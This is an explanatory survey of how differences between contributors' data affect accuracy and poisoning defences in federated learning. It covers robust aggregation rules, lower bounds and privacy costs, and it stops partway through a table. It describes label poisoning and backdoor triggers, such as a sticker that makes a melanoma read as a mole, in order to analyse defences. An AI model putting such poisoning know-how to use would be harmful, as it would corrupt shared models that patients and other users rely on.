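# Differences between contributors' data in joint training: effects on accuracy and on vulnerability to poisoning

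## Joint training, differences between contributors' data, and poisoning

Joint training means training one machine-learning model on data from several contributors, such as hospitals, companies or phone users. A contributor often has too few examples to train a good model alone, and privacy law may forbid it from sharing its records. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multinational company that is not allowed to gather its customers' data in one country. Contributors' data usually differ, which can lower the joint model's accuracy. The differences also make it harder to detect poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training by a contributor, because an honest contributor with unusual data may stand out just as much as a dishonest one.

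Suppose ten hospitals want a model that identifies which of ten conditions a photograph of a skin lesion shows. Each hospital has 1,000 labelled photographs. Eight see a typical mix of patients. The ninth, a specialist hospital, is honest but takes referrals from a whole region, so melanoma, which is rare elsewhere, makes up half of its photographs. The tenth is malicious, and the central server that coordinates the training does not know which hospital is which. Most experiments in this field use handwritten digits or pictures of everyday objects, with individual writers or artificial subsets of a public dataset in place of the hospitals, but the problem has the same structure.

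### One round of federated averaging

The simplest approach is to pool all 10,000 photographs. A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters. Training takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction of change in the parameters that would increase the error fastest), moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats. If the pool is well shuffled, nearly every batch mixes photographs from several hospitals. Whoever holds the pool can also look at a suspicious photograph and question its label. Even with pooled data, differences between the sources can reduce accuracy.

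Federated learning leaves the photographs where they are. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term together with the algorithm that later work still takes as its baseline, federated averaging. A round begins when the server sends the current parameters to the hospitals, or to a random fraction of them if there are very many. Each hospital starts from those parameters and trains on its own photographs for a fixed number of passes. It then returns its new parameters, or, what comes to the same thing, the change it made to the old ones, which is its update. The server averages what it receives, weighting each hospital by the size of its dataset:

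w_new = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k is the set of parameters that hospital k returned, n_k is its number of examples, and n is the total number of examples. With 1,000 photographs each, every hospital has a weight of one tenth. The server sends out w_new, and the next round begins.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks can produce a useful model when the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues found that the average of two digit-recognition models was better than either model when both had started from the same parameters, but far worse than either when they had started from different random ones. Federated averaging gives every contributor the same starting parameters in each round, so the first result is the relevant one.

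If all hospitals take part and each takes one step using all of its photographs, joint training is equivalent to pooling, because the weighted average of their gradients is the gradient on the pooled data. The difference comes from the extra steps that each hospital takes alone to save communication. During those steps each local model moves towards whatever suits the local data, and Li and colleagues describe how the average of such models can end up far from the best model for everybody. There were signs of this in the original experiments, in which McMahan's group divided images of digits among 100 clients and counted the rounds that a small network needed to reach 99% accuracy. With five local passes in small batches, it needed 20 rounds when the digits were shuffled and 229 when most clients held only two different digits. The one-step version needed 626 rounds on the shuffled digits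 and 483 on the divided ones. The uneven division therefore removed most of the saving from local work, although it did not slow the one-step version.

The more important change for security is that the server receives ten long lists of numbers and no photographs, so it can assess each hospital only by its update.

### How contributors' data differ

In a hospital's data, a photograph x and its label y follow a joint distribution, which factors as P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y). P(y) is how common each condition is, and P(x | y) describes how photographs of that condition look.

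In label skew, P(y) differs between contributors while P(x | y) stays the same. The specialist hospital's many melanomas are an example, provided that they look like other contributors' melanomas. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey whose taxonomy many later papers adopt, gives the example of kangaroos, which are found only in Australia or in zoos.

Conversely, feature shift occurs when P(x | y) differs between contributors while P(y) is equal. Chen, Huang and Ye (2024) define it this way in *Fair Federated Learning under Domain Skew with Local Consistency and Domain Diversity*, but call it domain skew. The specialist hospital would show feature shift if it saw the usual mix of conditions but photographed them through a magnifying lens. *A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (2025) gives a handwriting example, in which one client has thick pen strokes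 and another has thin ones.

Quantity skew means that some contributors hold far more examples than others. Quality can also differ, as when one hospital's old camera takes blurred pictures. Contributors can also disagree about labels, so that P(y | x) differs. For example, one hospital may call a borderline lesion melanoma where another does not. This last difference deserves more attention because a hospital with a different diagnostic convention and one that falsifies its labels depart from the other contributors in the same way, by giving familiar pictures unfamiliar labels. Yet Li and colleagues left conflicting labels out of their benchmark, reasoning that most federated studies assume a common relation between pictures and labels for the model to learn.

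The terminology is inconsistent. The 2019 survey uses "concept drift" for what Chen's group calls domain skew, and the survey on clustered learning uses "concept shift on features", while *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) reserves "feature shift" for a difference in P(x), the overall mix of inputs. The categories also overlap. *A Comprehensive Survey of Federated Transfer Learning* (2024) describes two hospitals whose patients differ in average body mass index, a difference in P(x). But a high index is a risk factor for diabetes, so the hospital with heavier patients will presumably also have more diabetics, and then P(y) differs as well. Below, "feature shift" always means that examples of the same class look or read differently.

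### How experimenters produce the differences

Real data from many hospitals is hard to obtain, and experimenters cannot control how much it differs between hospitals, so they usually divide one public dataset unevenly instead.

The crudest way to simulate differences between contributors' data is to limit the number of classes each contributor holds. McMahan and colleagues sorted 60,000 digit images by label, cut them into 200 shards of 300, and gave each of 100 clients two shards. They called this split pathological and meant it as a stress test. Li's group generalised the method to any number of classes per contributor, including one.

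A smoother way to vary the mix of classes between clients is to draw each client's mix from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of proportions that add up to one. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019), Hsu, Qi and Brown did this for 100 clients, each with 500 images from a ten-class dataset. The parameter α controls how uneven the mixes are. All clients approach the same mix as α grows without limit, and each client approaches holding a single class as α nears zero.

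The same α can mean different things in different papers. Hsu's group multiplied α by the overall class frequencies, so with ten equally common classes each class gets a parameter of α/10. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), a study of jointly tuned adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a large model), gives each class the full α. At α = 0.5 with ten classes, a class makes up 10% of a contributor's data on average under either convention, but by the Dirichlet variance formula the standard deviation of that share is about 24 percentage points under Hsu's convention and 12 under the other. Li's group instead drew, for each class, the proportions in which contributors share it out. Contributors then end up with different totals, which adds quantity skew to the label skew.

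Studies also disagree on what counts as a strong difference. The adapter study describes α = 0.5 as severe, but *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the splits used in published experiments, classifies values from about 0.3 to 1 as medium and only those of 0.1 and below as "extreme".

Besides label skew, experimenters can simulate feature shift by rotating one group's images, and poor data quality by adding noise. Li's benchmark adds more noise to each successive contributor's data.

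A natural split instead keeps the boundaries that the data came with. McMahan's group made each speaking role in Shakespeare's plays a contributor, for 1,146 in all. Others divide handwriting by writer or scans by hospital. Contributors in a natural split differ in several ways at once. Nguyen and colleagues recommend natural splits as the main test and Dirichlet splits for controlled comparison, because a Dirichlet split with a fixed α changes little except the label proportions and can make training look easier than it is in practice. Natural splits don't always produce large differences, though. Li's group divided digits by writer but then assigned the writers at random to ten contributors. Each contributor therefore had digits from many writers, whose individual styles must largely have averaged out.

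### What an attacker controls and what results

In label poisoning, a malicious contributor corrupts only its labels and otherwise trains as instructed. If the tenth hospital marks melanomas as harmless moles, for example, the joint model becomes more likely to miss melanomas. A Byzantine contributor has more power because it can send the server any update, including one that no data could have produced. The term covers faults as well as malice. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists a biased distribution of the data among the machines as a possible cause of Byzantine failure, so the honest specialist hospital would count as faulty.

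An attacker can create a backdoor with either corrupted data or a manipulated update. The model then behaves normally until an input carries a chosen trigger. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu, 2021) gives the example of a model that recognises blue cars correctly but takes a blue car with a certain logo for a plane. In the hospital example, the trigger might be a coloured sticker beside the lesion, which would make the model report a melanoma as a mole. Corrupted data do not always create a backdoor in federated learning. Nguyen's review cites work by Bhagoji and colleagues in which averaging diluted the poison until it had little effect.

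Three measures recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test inputs without a trigger. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the class, contributor or source where the model is least accurate. If the model is right on 95% of photographs from nine hospitals and on 50% from the specialist, overall accuracy is 90.5% and worst-group accuracy is 50%. Some papers report a gap instead; Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu subtract the accuracy of the worst class from that of the best.

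Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. It excludes inputs that already belong to that class, because with ten equally common classes, counting them would give a model with no backdoor a score of about 10%.

Clean accuracy is almost useless for detecting a backdoor. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu trained a model on pictures of clothing with ten contributors, one of them malicious, a setup very close to the hospital example. At α = 1, clean accuracy was 90.1% without the attack and 89.9% with it, but the attacked model classified 64% of the pictures with the trigger as the attacker's chosen class. Diluting the malicious contributor's influence among ten contributors was evidently not enough to protect the model.

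### Four ways to combine ten updates

Since the server receives only updates, the natural defence is to replace the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Such rules are called robust aggregation. In a model with a single parameter, each update is one number, and the eight ordinary hospitals might send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3.

In the first case, the specialist's data resemble everyone else's, and the specialist sends 1.0. The malicious hospital sends −19. The server's target is the average of the nine honest updates, which is 1.0.

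The plain mean of all ten is −1.0, a full step in the wrong direction. Blanchard and colleagues proved that any weighted average has this weakness, because a single Byzantine contributor with nonzero weight can make the result anything it chooses.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. With ten values, it is the average of the fifth and sixth in sorted order, here 1.0. The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest, where f is the number of malicious contributors the server allows for. With f = 1, it drops −19 and 1.3 and gives 0.96.

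Krum, the rule that Blanchard's group proposed, selects a single update and returns it unchanged. It scores each update by the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the one with the lowest score. With ten hospitals and f = 1, that means seven neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.19 and the update of −19 scores about 2,780, so Krum returns 1.0. The score must count only near neighbours, because if it counted every update, two attackers could cooperate. One could submit an extreme update to shift the average, and the other could submit an update at the new average, which would then have the lowest score.

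Now suppose the specialist's data differ, with half of its photographs showing melanoma, and its honest update is 5.5. The malicious hospital is more careful this time and sends 0.95. The average of the nine honest updates is now 1.5.

| Rule | Honest hospitals agree (honest average 1.0) | Specialist differs (honest average 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.0 | 1.45 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
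| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The trimmed mean drops the specialist's 5.5 and the lowest value, 0.7, but keeps the malicious hospital's 0.95. The median would be the same if the specialist had sent 1.4 or 50. Krum gives the specialist's update a score of about 138 and selects the malicious hospital's update, which has the lowest score, 0.18. The plain mean, which failed badly in the first case, comes closest to the average of the honest updates in the second.

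As a single number, 0.95 does little harm. But McMahan's larger digit-recognition network had 1,663,370 parameters, and an update with that many values can contain a backdoor in directions that add little to its total distance from the other updates.

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) uses a version of Krum that counts the n − f nearest updates, including the candidate itself. On these numbers, that version picks an honest update of 1.0 instead of 0.95, but it still ignores the specialist. The paper treats f, the number of malicious contributors, as an estimate because a server rarely knows the true number. A lower estimate does not help much either. With f = 0, the trimmed mean keeps the specialist's update, but it is then the plain mean, which an update of −19 can wreck.

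Blanchard's guarantee for the Krum aggregation rule assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution. An honest specialist whose patients differ from other contributors' breaks that assumption. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) observe in *Fixing by Mixing* that a Byzantine machine can hardly be distinguished from an honest outlier. This difficulty puts a provable lower limit on the error of any aggregation rule.

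## Proofs about contributors who may send anything

A malicious hospital can send the server exactly the updates that an honest specialist would send. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) uses this fact to derive a lower bound on the error of every training algorithm. The proof compares two situations in which the server receives identical messages but different contributors are honest.

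### Identical messages, different honest groups

Suppose the model has one parameter, x, and nine of ten hospitals have the loss x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. The gradients from the tenth hospital fit a different loss, x²/2 − 10x, which is lowest at x = 10.

In the first situation, the tenth hospital is an honest specialist. The server should then minimise the average loss of all ten, x²/2 − x, so the best model is x = 1. In the second situation, the tenth hospital is malicious and answers every request as the specialist would. The server should then minimise the average loss of the other nine only, so the best model is x = 0.

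Whatever parameters the server sends out, it gets the same ten replies in both situations. An algorithm that uses only the replies must therefore give the same answer in both (or, if it makes random choices, the same distribution of answers). The answer x = 0.5 has a loss 0.125 above the minimum in each situation, and any other answer does worse in one of them. Longer training, a record of past rounds or a better statistical test would not help, because the replies are identical. To do better, the server would need outside information, such as a reference set.

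The general version allows a share f/n of malicious contributors and assumes that the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their mean is at most G². If every loss has curvature μ, the excess loss in one of the two situations is at least (f/n) · G²/(8μ). (The paper has 4μ, but its own loss functions give 8μ.) In the hospital example the average squared distance is 9, which is within a limit of G² = 10, and the formula again gives 0.1 × 10/8 = 0.125.

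### Two measures of how far honest gradients differ

Write L_i for the loss of contributor i on its own data, H for the set of honest contributors, L_H for their average loss, and θ for the model's parameters. The assumption in the proof above is G-dissimilarity, which requires that for every θ

(1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖∇L_i(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G²

*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that this condition fails even for ordinary least-squares regression. In its example, two honest contributors with one data point each fit a line through the origin with slope θ. The first has input 1 and target 0, so its loss is θ²/2 and its gradient is θ. The second has input 0 and target 1, so its loss is ½ whatever the slope, and its gradient is always 0. The average gradient is θ/2, each contributor's gradient lies θ/2 away from it, and the average squared distance is θ²/4.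 Because θ can be arbitrarily large, no fixed G² bounds this average for every θ.

The remedy is to let the limit grow with the average gradient. Under (G, B)-dissimilarity,

(1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖∇L_i(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇L_H(θ)‖²

In the regression example the squared average gradient is also θ²/4, so the condition holds exactly with G = 0 and B = 1.

The average gradient is zero at the best joint model, so G² alone limits the disagreement there. B describes differences in scale away from that point, such as when one contributor's loss is much steeper than another's.

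### The breakdown point

B turns out to limit how many malicious contributors any algorithm can tolerate. The theorem of Allouah and colleagues concerns an average honest loss that is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least μ everywhere, and honest contributors who satisfy (G, B)-dissimilarity with G > 0. An algorithm can guarantee a finite error against f malicious contributors among n only if

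f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and even then its excess loss can be as large as

(1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

The limit on f/n is the breakdown point. With B = 0 it is the classical one half. For n = 20 contributors the theorem gives:

| B² | Malicious share must be below | Most malicious contributors among 20 | f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 | 3/14 ≈ 0.21 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 3/8 ≈ 0.38 |
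| 4 | 1/6 | 3 | 3/2 = 1.5 |

With the same G, the error bound for three malicious contributors is seven times as large at B² = 4 as at B² = 0. At B² = 4, a fourth malicious contributor would remove every guarantee.

The proof again uses two situations, this time with f malicious contributors in each. It divides the contributors into three groups with quadratic losses:

- f contributors have the loss (α/2)‖θ − z‖², lowest at some point z.
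- n − 2f contributors have the loss (1/2K)‖θ‖², lowest at zero.
- f contributors have the loss (α/2)‖θ‖², also lowest at zero.

The large middle group is always honest. Either the last group is malicious, or the first group is, and the server cannot tell which.

For n = 20, f = 3 and B² = 4, the proof sets α = 5μ and K = 7/μ. The three contributors in the first group pull the model towards z with a combined strength of 15μ, while the fourteen in the middle pull it towards zero with a combined strength of 2μ. The best model therefore lies 15/17 of the way from zero to z if the first group is honest, and at zero if it is malicious. A few honest contributors with steep losses can thus outweigh a large majority with flat ones. A server that ignores a small group of outliers may be ignoring the contributors who matter most to the joint model.

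G limits how far away z can be, and B limits how flat the middle group's losses can be. The flattest choice in the proof is K = 1/(μ(1 − fB²/(n − 2f))). For three malicious contributors among twenty, μK is 1 at B² = 0, 1.75 at B² = 2 and 7 at B² = 4. Multiplying these values by 3/14 gives the last column of the table. At B² = 14/3, where 3/20 is exactly the breakdown point, K no longer has an upper limit, so z can be arbitrarily far away and the error grows with its distance. The construction of Karimireddy and colleagues gave every contributor the same curvature, so it could not show this effect.

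The requirement that G > 0 excludes the case where one model minimises every honest contributor's loss at once. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that when G = 0, training can reach this model despite malicious contributors. Towards the end of training the honest gradients all approach zero, so a damaging update stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that most realistic neural networks satisfy G = 0, because they have enough parameters to fit everybody's data.

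The exception is narrow because the theorem requires the malicious share to be below 1/(60cB²), where c is a constant of the aggregation rule. The paper's proof gives c a value of at least 16 for the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) after bucketing, so at B² = 1 the guarantee covers fewer than one malicious contributor in 960. The constants are probably stricter than necessary. But contributors who disagree about labels fall outside the exception whatever the constants are, because no model can fit the data of two hospitals that label the same lesion differently.

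### Mixing updates before aggregation

Robust rules such as the median work best when honest updates resemble one another, so a server can try to make them more alike first. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates into random buckets of s, averages each bucket, and applies a robust rule to the averages. In their motivating example, almost equal numbers of contributors hold +1 and −1. The true mean is about 0, but the median and Krum return either +1 or −1. If there are many contributors and the server pairs them at random, about half of the pairs contain one of each and average to 0, so the median of the pairs' averages is almost always 0.

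Bucketing with s updates per bucket reduces the variance of the honest inputs by a factor of s. However, one malicious update contaminates its whole bucket, so the malicious share of the inputs can rise by the same factor. For example, if one of ten hospitals is malicious and each bucket holds two updates, one of the five buckets is contaminated.

In their tests on handwritten digits, robust rules lowered accuracy even without an attacker. With twenty honest contributors, data split by class, and some classes much rarer than others, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, the median 80.4% and the geometric median 82.6%. The median and the geometric median had learned only the most common digits. Pairing the updates raised them to 95.6% and 97.3%. In a second test, five of 25 contributors were malicious and copied an honest contributor's updates, so no filter could have caught them. Plain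 averaging, which has no defence, reached 92.7% against this attack, while Krum reached 37.3% and the median 64.3%. Pairing raised Krum to 53.2% and the median to 78.6%.

Allouah and colleagues' *Fixing by Mixing* introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, which selects the updates to average by distance instead of at random. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the hospital example, ten hospitals each send a one-number update, and the eight ordinary ones send values between 0.7 and 1.3. When the specialist sends 1.0 and the malicious hospital sends −19, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return exactly the honest average of 1.0 after mixing. When the specialist sends 5.5 and the malicious hospital sends 0.95, mixing changes the specialist's update to 1.53 and the other nine to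 0.994. All three rules then return 0.994, although the honest average is 1.5.

No better method of mixing could fix this. If the hospital that sent 5.5 were malicious and the one that sent 0.95 were honest, the honest average would be exactly 0.994. Any answer is at least 0.25 away from either that average or the actual honest average. Pairing also doesn't help, because the pair containing 5.5 has the highest average and so is not the median. Mixing is much more useful when many honest contributors differ from one another than when one honest contributor differs from everyone else.

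*Fixing by Mixing* expresses the general limit through a robustness coefficient, κ. An aggregation rule has coefficient κ if, whichever n − f contributors are honest, the squared distance between its output and their average is at most κ times the variance of their updates. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). For example, suppose that seventeen of twenty contributors send 0 and three send 1. If the three are malicious, the honest updates have no variance, so the rule must return 0. If three of the zeros are malicious instead, the rule receives the same updates and still returns 0, but the honest average is 3/17 and the honest variance is 42/289. The squared error is then 3/14 of the variance, which equals f/(n − 2f). The same bound applies to bucketing or mixing followed by a median, because the combination is itself an aggregation rule.

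A rule's coefficient limits the training error. Allouah and colleagues proved in *Robust Distributed Learning* that if κB² < 1, gradient descent using a rule with coefficient κ ends at most κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)) above the minimum loss. A rule at the floor would come within a factor of four of their lower bound, but they knew of no such rule. Nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a constant factor of the floor by turning a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f), which shrinks as the malicious share shrinks. Without it, the coefficients of Krum and the median stay near 1 or above even if only one contributor in a thousand is malicious.

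However, the constant matters for groups of ordinary size. With three malicious contributors among twenty, the guaranteed coefficient after mixing is at best 12/7, eight times the floor. The convergence theorem then requires B² to be below 7/12, but the lower bound does not rule out values up to 14/3. Theory does not establish whether the method works when B² is between 7/12 and 14/3.

Even the coefficients of well-known rules are uncertain. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, found that analyses previously described as tight were loose. They also gave the first proof of robustness for MultiKrum, a variant that practitioners generally prefer to Krum and that averages several updates with the lowest Krum scores. For three malicious contributors among twenty, where the floor is 0.21, their formulas place Krum's coefficient between 1.1 and 7.1, and MultiKrum's,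 with seventeen updates selected, between 0.86 and 3.4.

In experiments, nearest-neighbour mixing had clearly higher worst-case accuracy than bucketing. *Fixing by Mixing* reports tests on handwritten digits with seventeen contributors, four of them malicious, under strong label skew (α = 0.1). Without malicious contributors, plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy. The table gives each defence's lowest accuracy across five attacks, in per cent.

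| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

These figures overstate the accuracy each method would reach in practice, because they record the best test accuracy at any point in training, and a server without test data would not know when to stop. Mixing also did not improve accuracy against every attack. Against one of them, the geometric median scored 92.0% alone and 81.3% after mixing. The worst case is more useful to a server that does not know which attack to expect, and the best worst-case accuracy was still 19 points below training without attackers.

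Mixing did not raise the tolerable share of malicious contributors close to one half either. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, ten honest contributors, each with data from a single digit class, trained a simple linear classifier together with one to nine malicious contributors, who reversed the sign of their updates. Even with nearest-neighbour mixing, Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians all failed once the malicious share exceeded a quarter, which is the breakdown point for B² = 2. This agreement is suggestive, but testing four rules against one attack is not enough to establish that every other rule would have failed at the same point.

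### Noisy gradients

The convergence theorem above assumes that each contributor computes its gradient on all of its data. In practice contributors use small random batches, and the added noise makes honest updates differ even more. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) splits the final error into a Byzantine error, which no amount of computation removes, and an optimisation error, which shrinks as contributors compute more gradients.

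For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they proved that the number of gradient computations needed for an optimisation error e grows at least in proportion to

σ² · (ρ · f/n + 1/(n − f)) / e⁴

when noise dominates. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and ρ measures how inaccurate the aggregation rule is. The second term in the brackets is the ordinary cost of noise, and it falls as more honest contributors join. The first does not fall if the malicious share stays the same, so a larger federation gains less from its size when some of its members are malicious. Halving e takes sixteen times as many computations. Shi's group also designed an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. Their results use G-dissimilarity, so they do not cover the effect of B.

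Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extended the analysis of noisy gradients to (G, B)-dissimilarity. If contributors send gradients from random batches, the squared gradient of the average honest loss settles at a level of the order of

κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²)

If each contributor instead sends a running average of its recent gradients, known as local momentum, the σ² term disappears and κG²/(1 − κB²) remains. Averaging over time cancels noise that changes from batch to batch, but a specialist hospital's patients differ from other hospitals' patients in every batch.

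Their experiments with seventeen contributors separate the two effects. With similar data and batches of a single image, the version without momentum did much worse than plain averaging, and momentum closed the gap. With strong label skew and batches of 64, momentum made almost no difference, and both versions stayed below plain averaging. These tests included no attackers, so the defence itself caused the remaining gap. The gap arises as in the example of seventeen zeros and three ones, where a robust rule must return 0 in case the three contributors who sent ones are malicious. If all twenty contributors are honest, the squared error is 3/17 of the variance. Ruan and colleagues credit the general form of this result, f/(n − f), to Yang and colleagues.

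Ruan's group also proved matching lower bounds, but they used an aggregation rule designed to make the largest error its κ allows in every round. The bounds therefore show that no better guarantee can be derived from κ, G, B and σ alone. A particular rule, such as the trimmed mean, could still do better than the guarantee based on its κ.

### The added cost of privacy

The parameters that hospitals share can reveal information about their photographs. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. In its user-level form, replacing one hospital's entire dataset can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The noise makes robust aggregation harder because it is meant to hide differences between contributors that a robust rule relies on.

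Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, proved a lower bound for the case in which all hospitals trust the server to add the noise. For a model with d parameters, the expected squared gradient of the average honest loss at the end of training is, up to a constant factor, at least

(f/n) · G² + (1 + f/n) · d · G² · log(1/δ) / (ε²(n − f)²)

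The proof treats three cases and takes the largest of the resulting errors. With privacy and no malicious contributors, training is at least as hard as estimating an average privately, for which the minimum error is known. With malicious contributors and no privacy, the two-situation argument applies. With both, the proof divides contributors into groups whose data point in opposite directions or in none, and combines these groups into situations that no private algorithm can tell apart. The number of photographs per hospital does not appear in the bound, because in the worst case a hospital holds many copies of the same photograph.

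For large models, the privacy term can easily be the larger of the two. With the 1,663,370 parameters of McMahan's digit network and 1,000 honest contributors, d/(n − f)² is already about 1.7, and the factor log(1/δ)/ε² raises it further, while f/n is always below one half. The interaction between privacy and robustness looks small by comparison, because it enters through the factor 1 + f/n, which lies between 1 and 1.5. A bound that holds only up to a constant cannot show a difference of that size, so at this precision the two terms simply add.

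The same paper gives an algorithm that attains the bound for strongly convex losses. One contributor's data can greatly change the output of a median or a similar rule, so privacy requires adding a lot of noise to that output, which may prevent training from settling near a good model. The algorithm therefore blends each contributor's message with the server's previous update before aggregation, which reduces each contributor's influence and the noise required.

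### What the error measures

The lower bounds are worst-case results. Some collection of loss functions forces the stated error on every algorithm, but the data of twenty real hospitals may not. The bounds also assume that a malicious contributor can imitate any loss function. A contributor that can only relabel its photographs may be unable to do so, and tighter results exist for attackers whose effect is bounded. The convergence guarantees cover only training in which each contributor sends one gradient or running average per round, whereas in federated averaging each contributor usually takes many local steps.

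A more important limitation is that all of these theorems concern the honest contributors' average loss on their training data, which can hide large differences between contributors. In the first example of this section, the best joint model with an honest specialist is x = 1. With that model, each of the nine ordinary hospitals has a loss 0.5 above its own minimum, while the specialist's loss is 40.5 above its minimum, even though there is no attacker. An algorithm that finds x = 1 has made no error by the theorems' standard. The specialist might do better to collaborate only in part and keep a model of its own.

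Average loss similarly fails to capture backdoors, because honest contributors' training data normally contain no triggered inputs, so a model's response to the trigger has no direct effect on the loss. In the clothing experiment by Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu, a working backdoor left clean accuracy almost unchanged. A guarantee that the loss is close to its minimum does not rule out such a model. The lower bounds also do not imply that a backdoor must succeed, since the excess loss they prove could come from mistakes on ordinary inputs. Karimireddy and colleagues described targeted backdoors as a challenging open problem and restricted their own work to overall accuracy.

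## Proofs and tests for attackers who can only corrupt their data

A malicious hospital that can only falsify labels may be unable to produce an update as extreme as −19. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that plain averaging can do better than robust aggregation against this weaker attacker if honest contributors' data differ enough. The paper's motivating example is a well-secured email system whose users can mark spam as legitimate mail but cannot alter the program that trains the filter.

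### Why false labels have a bounded effect

Let ξ be the largest distance between any honest contributor's gradient and the average honest gradient, and let A be the largest distance between any poisoned contributor's gradient and that average. A Byzantine contributor can make A as large as it likes. For label poisoning, Peng and colleagues proved an upper limit on A in softmax regression, a linear classifier that computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities.

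For a photograph with pixel values a, the part of the gradient that belongs to class k is

(p_k − y_k) · a

where p_k is the probability the model gives to class k, and y_k is 1 if the label is k and 0 otherwise. A false label moves the 1 from one class to another. It leaves the pixels alone, and p_k − y_k stays between −1 and 1, so the size of the photograph's pixel values limits the damage. With K classes and no negative pixel values, A is at most 2√K · M. To find M, average each contributor's photographs pixel by pixel and take the length of the longest resulting vector.

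The same upper limit applies to ξ, so comparing A with ξ also requires a lower limit on ξ. Suppose each honest contributor holds a single class that no other honest contributor has. When all parameters are zero, the model gives every class a probability of 1/K, and each honest contributor's gradient update raises the probability of a different class. With R honest contributors, ξ is at least (1 − 1/R)(1 − 1/K) · M if the poisoned contributor's photographs are about as bright as the others. For ten classes and nine honest contributors, ξ is at least 0.8M and A is at most 6.3M, so A is no more than about eight times ξ, however many labels are false.

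In the experiments where each contributor held only one class of data, the measured values of A and ξ were close. There is no proof that A is bounded for neural networks, but it stayed bounded in the training runs that Peng's group measured.

### The error of the mean and of robust rules

If a share δ of the contributors is poisoned, the plain mean of all gradients differs from the honest average by at most δA, because each poisoned contributor shifts the mean by only its own deviation divided by the number of contributors. In the hospital example, the mean was off by 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055 when the malicious hospital sent 0.95 and the honest average was 1.5, and by 0.1 × 20 = 2 when it sent −19 and the honest average was 1.0. The mean's guarantee is useless in the second case, and a server that receives only updates cannot check whether a contributor followed the procedure.

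A robust rule's output differs from the honest average by at most ρξ, where the coefficient ρ depends on the rule and on δ. After long training, the average squared gradient of the honest loss is of order δ²A² for the mean and ρ²ξ² for a robust rule. Peng and colleagues also proved that no algorithm that ignores contributors' identities can guarantee a value below order δ² · min(A², ξ²). Their proof again compares two situations with identical messages, but the two losses now correspond to two possible labels. The mean matches this bound when A is no larger than ξ. When honest data are similar, ξ is small but A is not, so a robust rule can do better than the mean.

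Most of the difference between the factor δ² and the much larger f/n in the worst-case bounds for Byzantine contributors comes from how each bound measures spread. The f/n bounds use the average squared distance of the gradients from their mean, while the δ² bound uses the square of the largest distance. In the earlier example with nine ordinary hospitals and a specialist, the average squared distance was 9 and the largest distance was also 9. With δ and f/n both equal to 0.1, the f/n formula gives 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and the δ² formula gives 0.01 × 81 = 0.81.

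Peng's group also included two other robust rules in its comparison. FABA repeatedly discards the update farthest from the average of those that remain. Centred clipping starts from a reference point and limits how far any one update can pull the result away from it. The second column gives the published orders of error when A is of the same order as ξ, and the third evaluates them at δ = 0.1. The last column restores the constants in ρ² for nine honest contributors.

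| Rule | Order of error | Factor of ξ² at δ = 0.1 | Factor with the constants in ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | δ²ξ² | 0.010 | 0.010 · (A/ξ)² |
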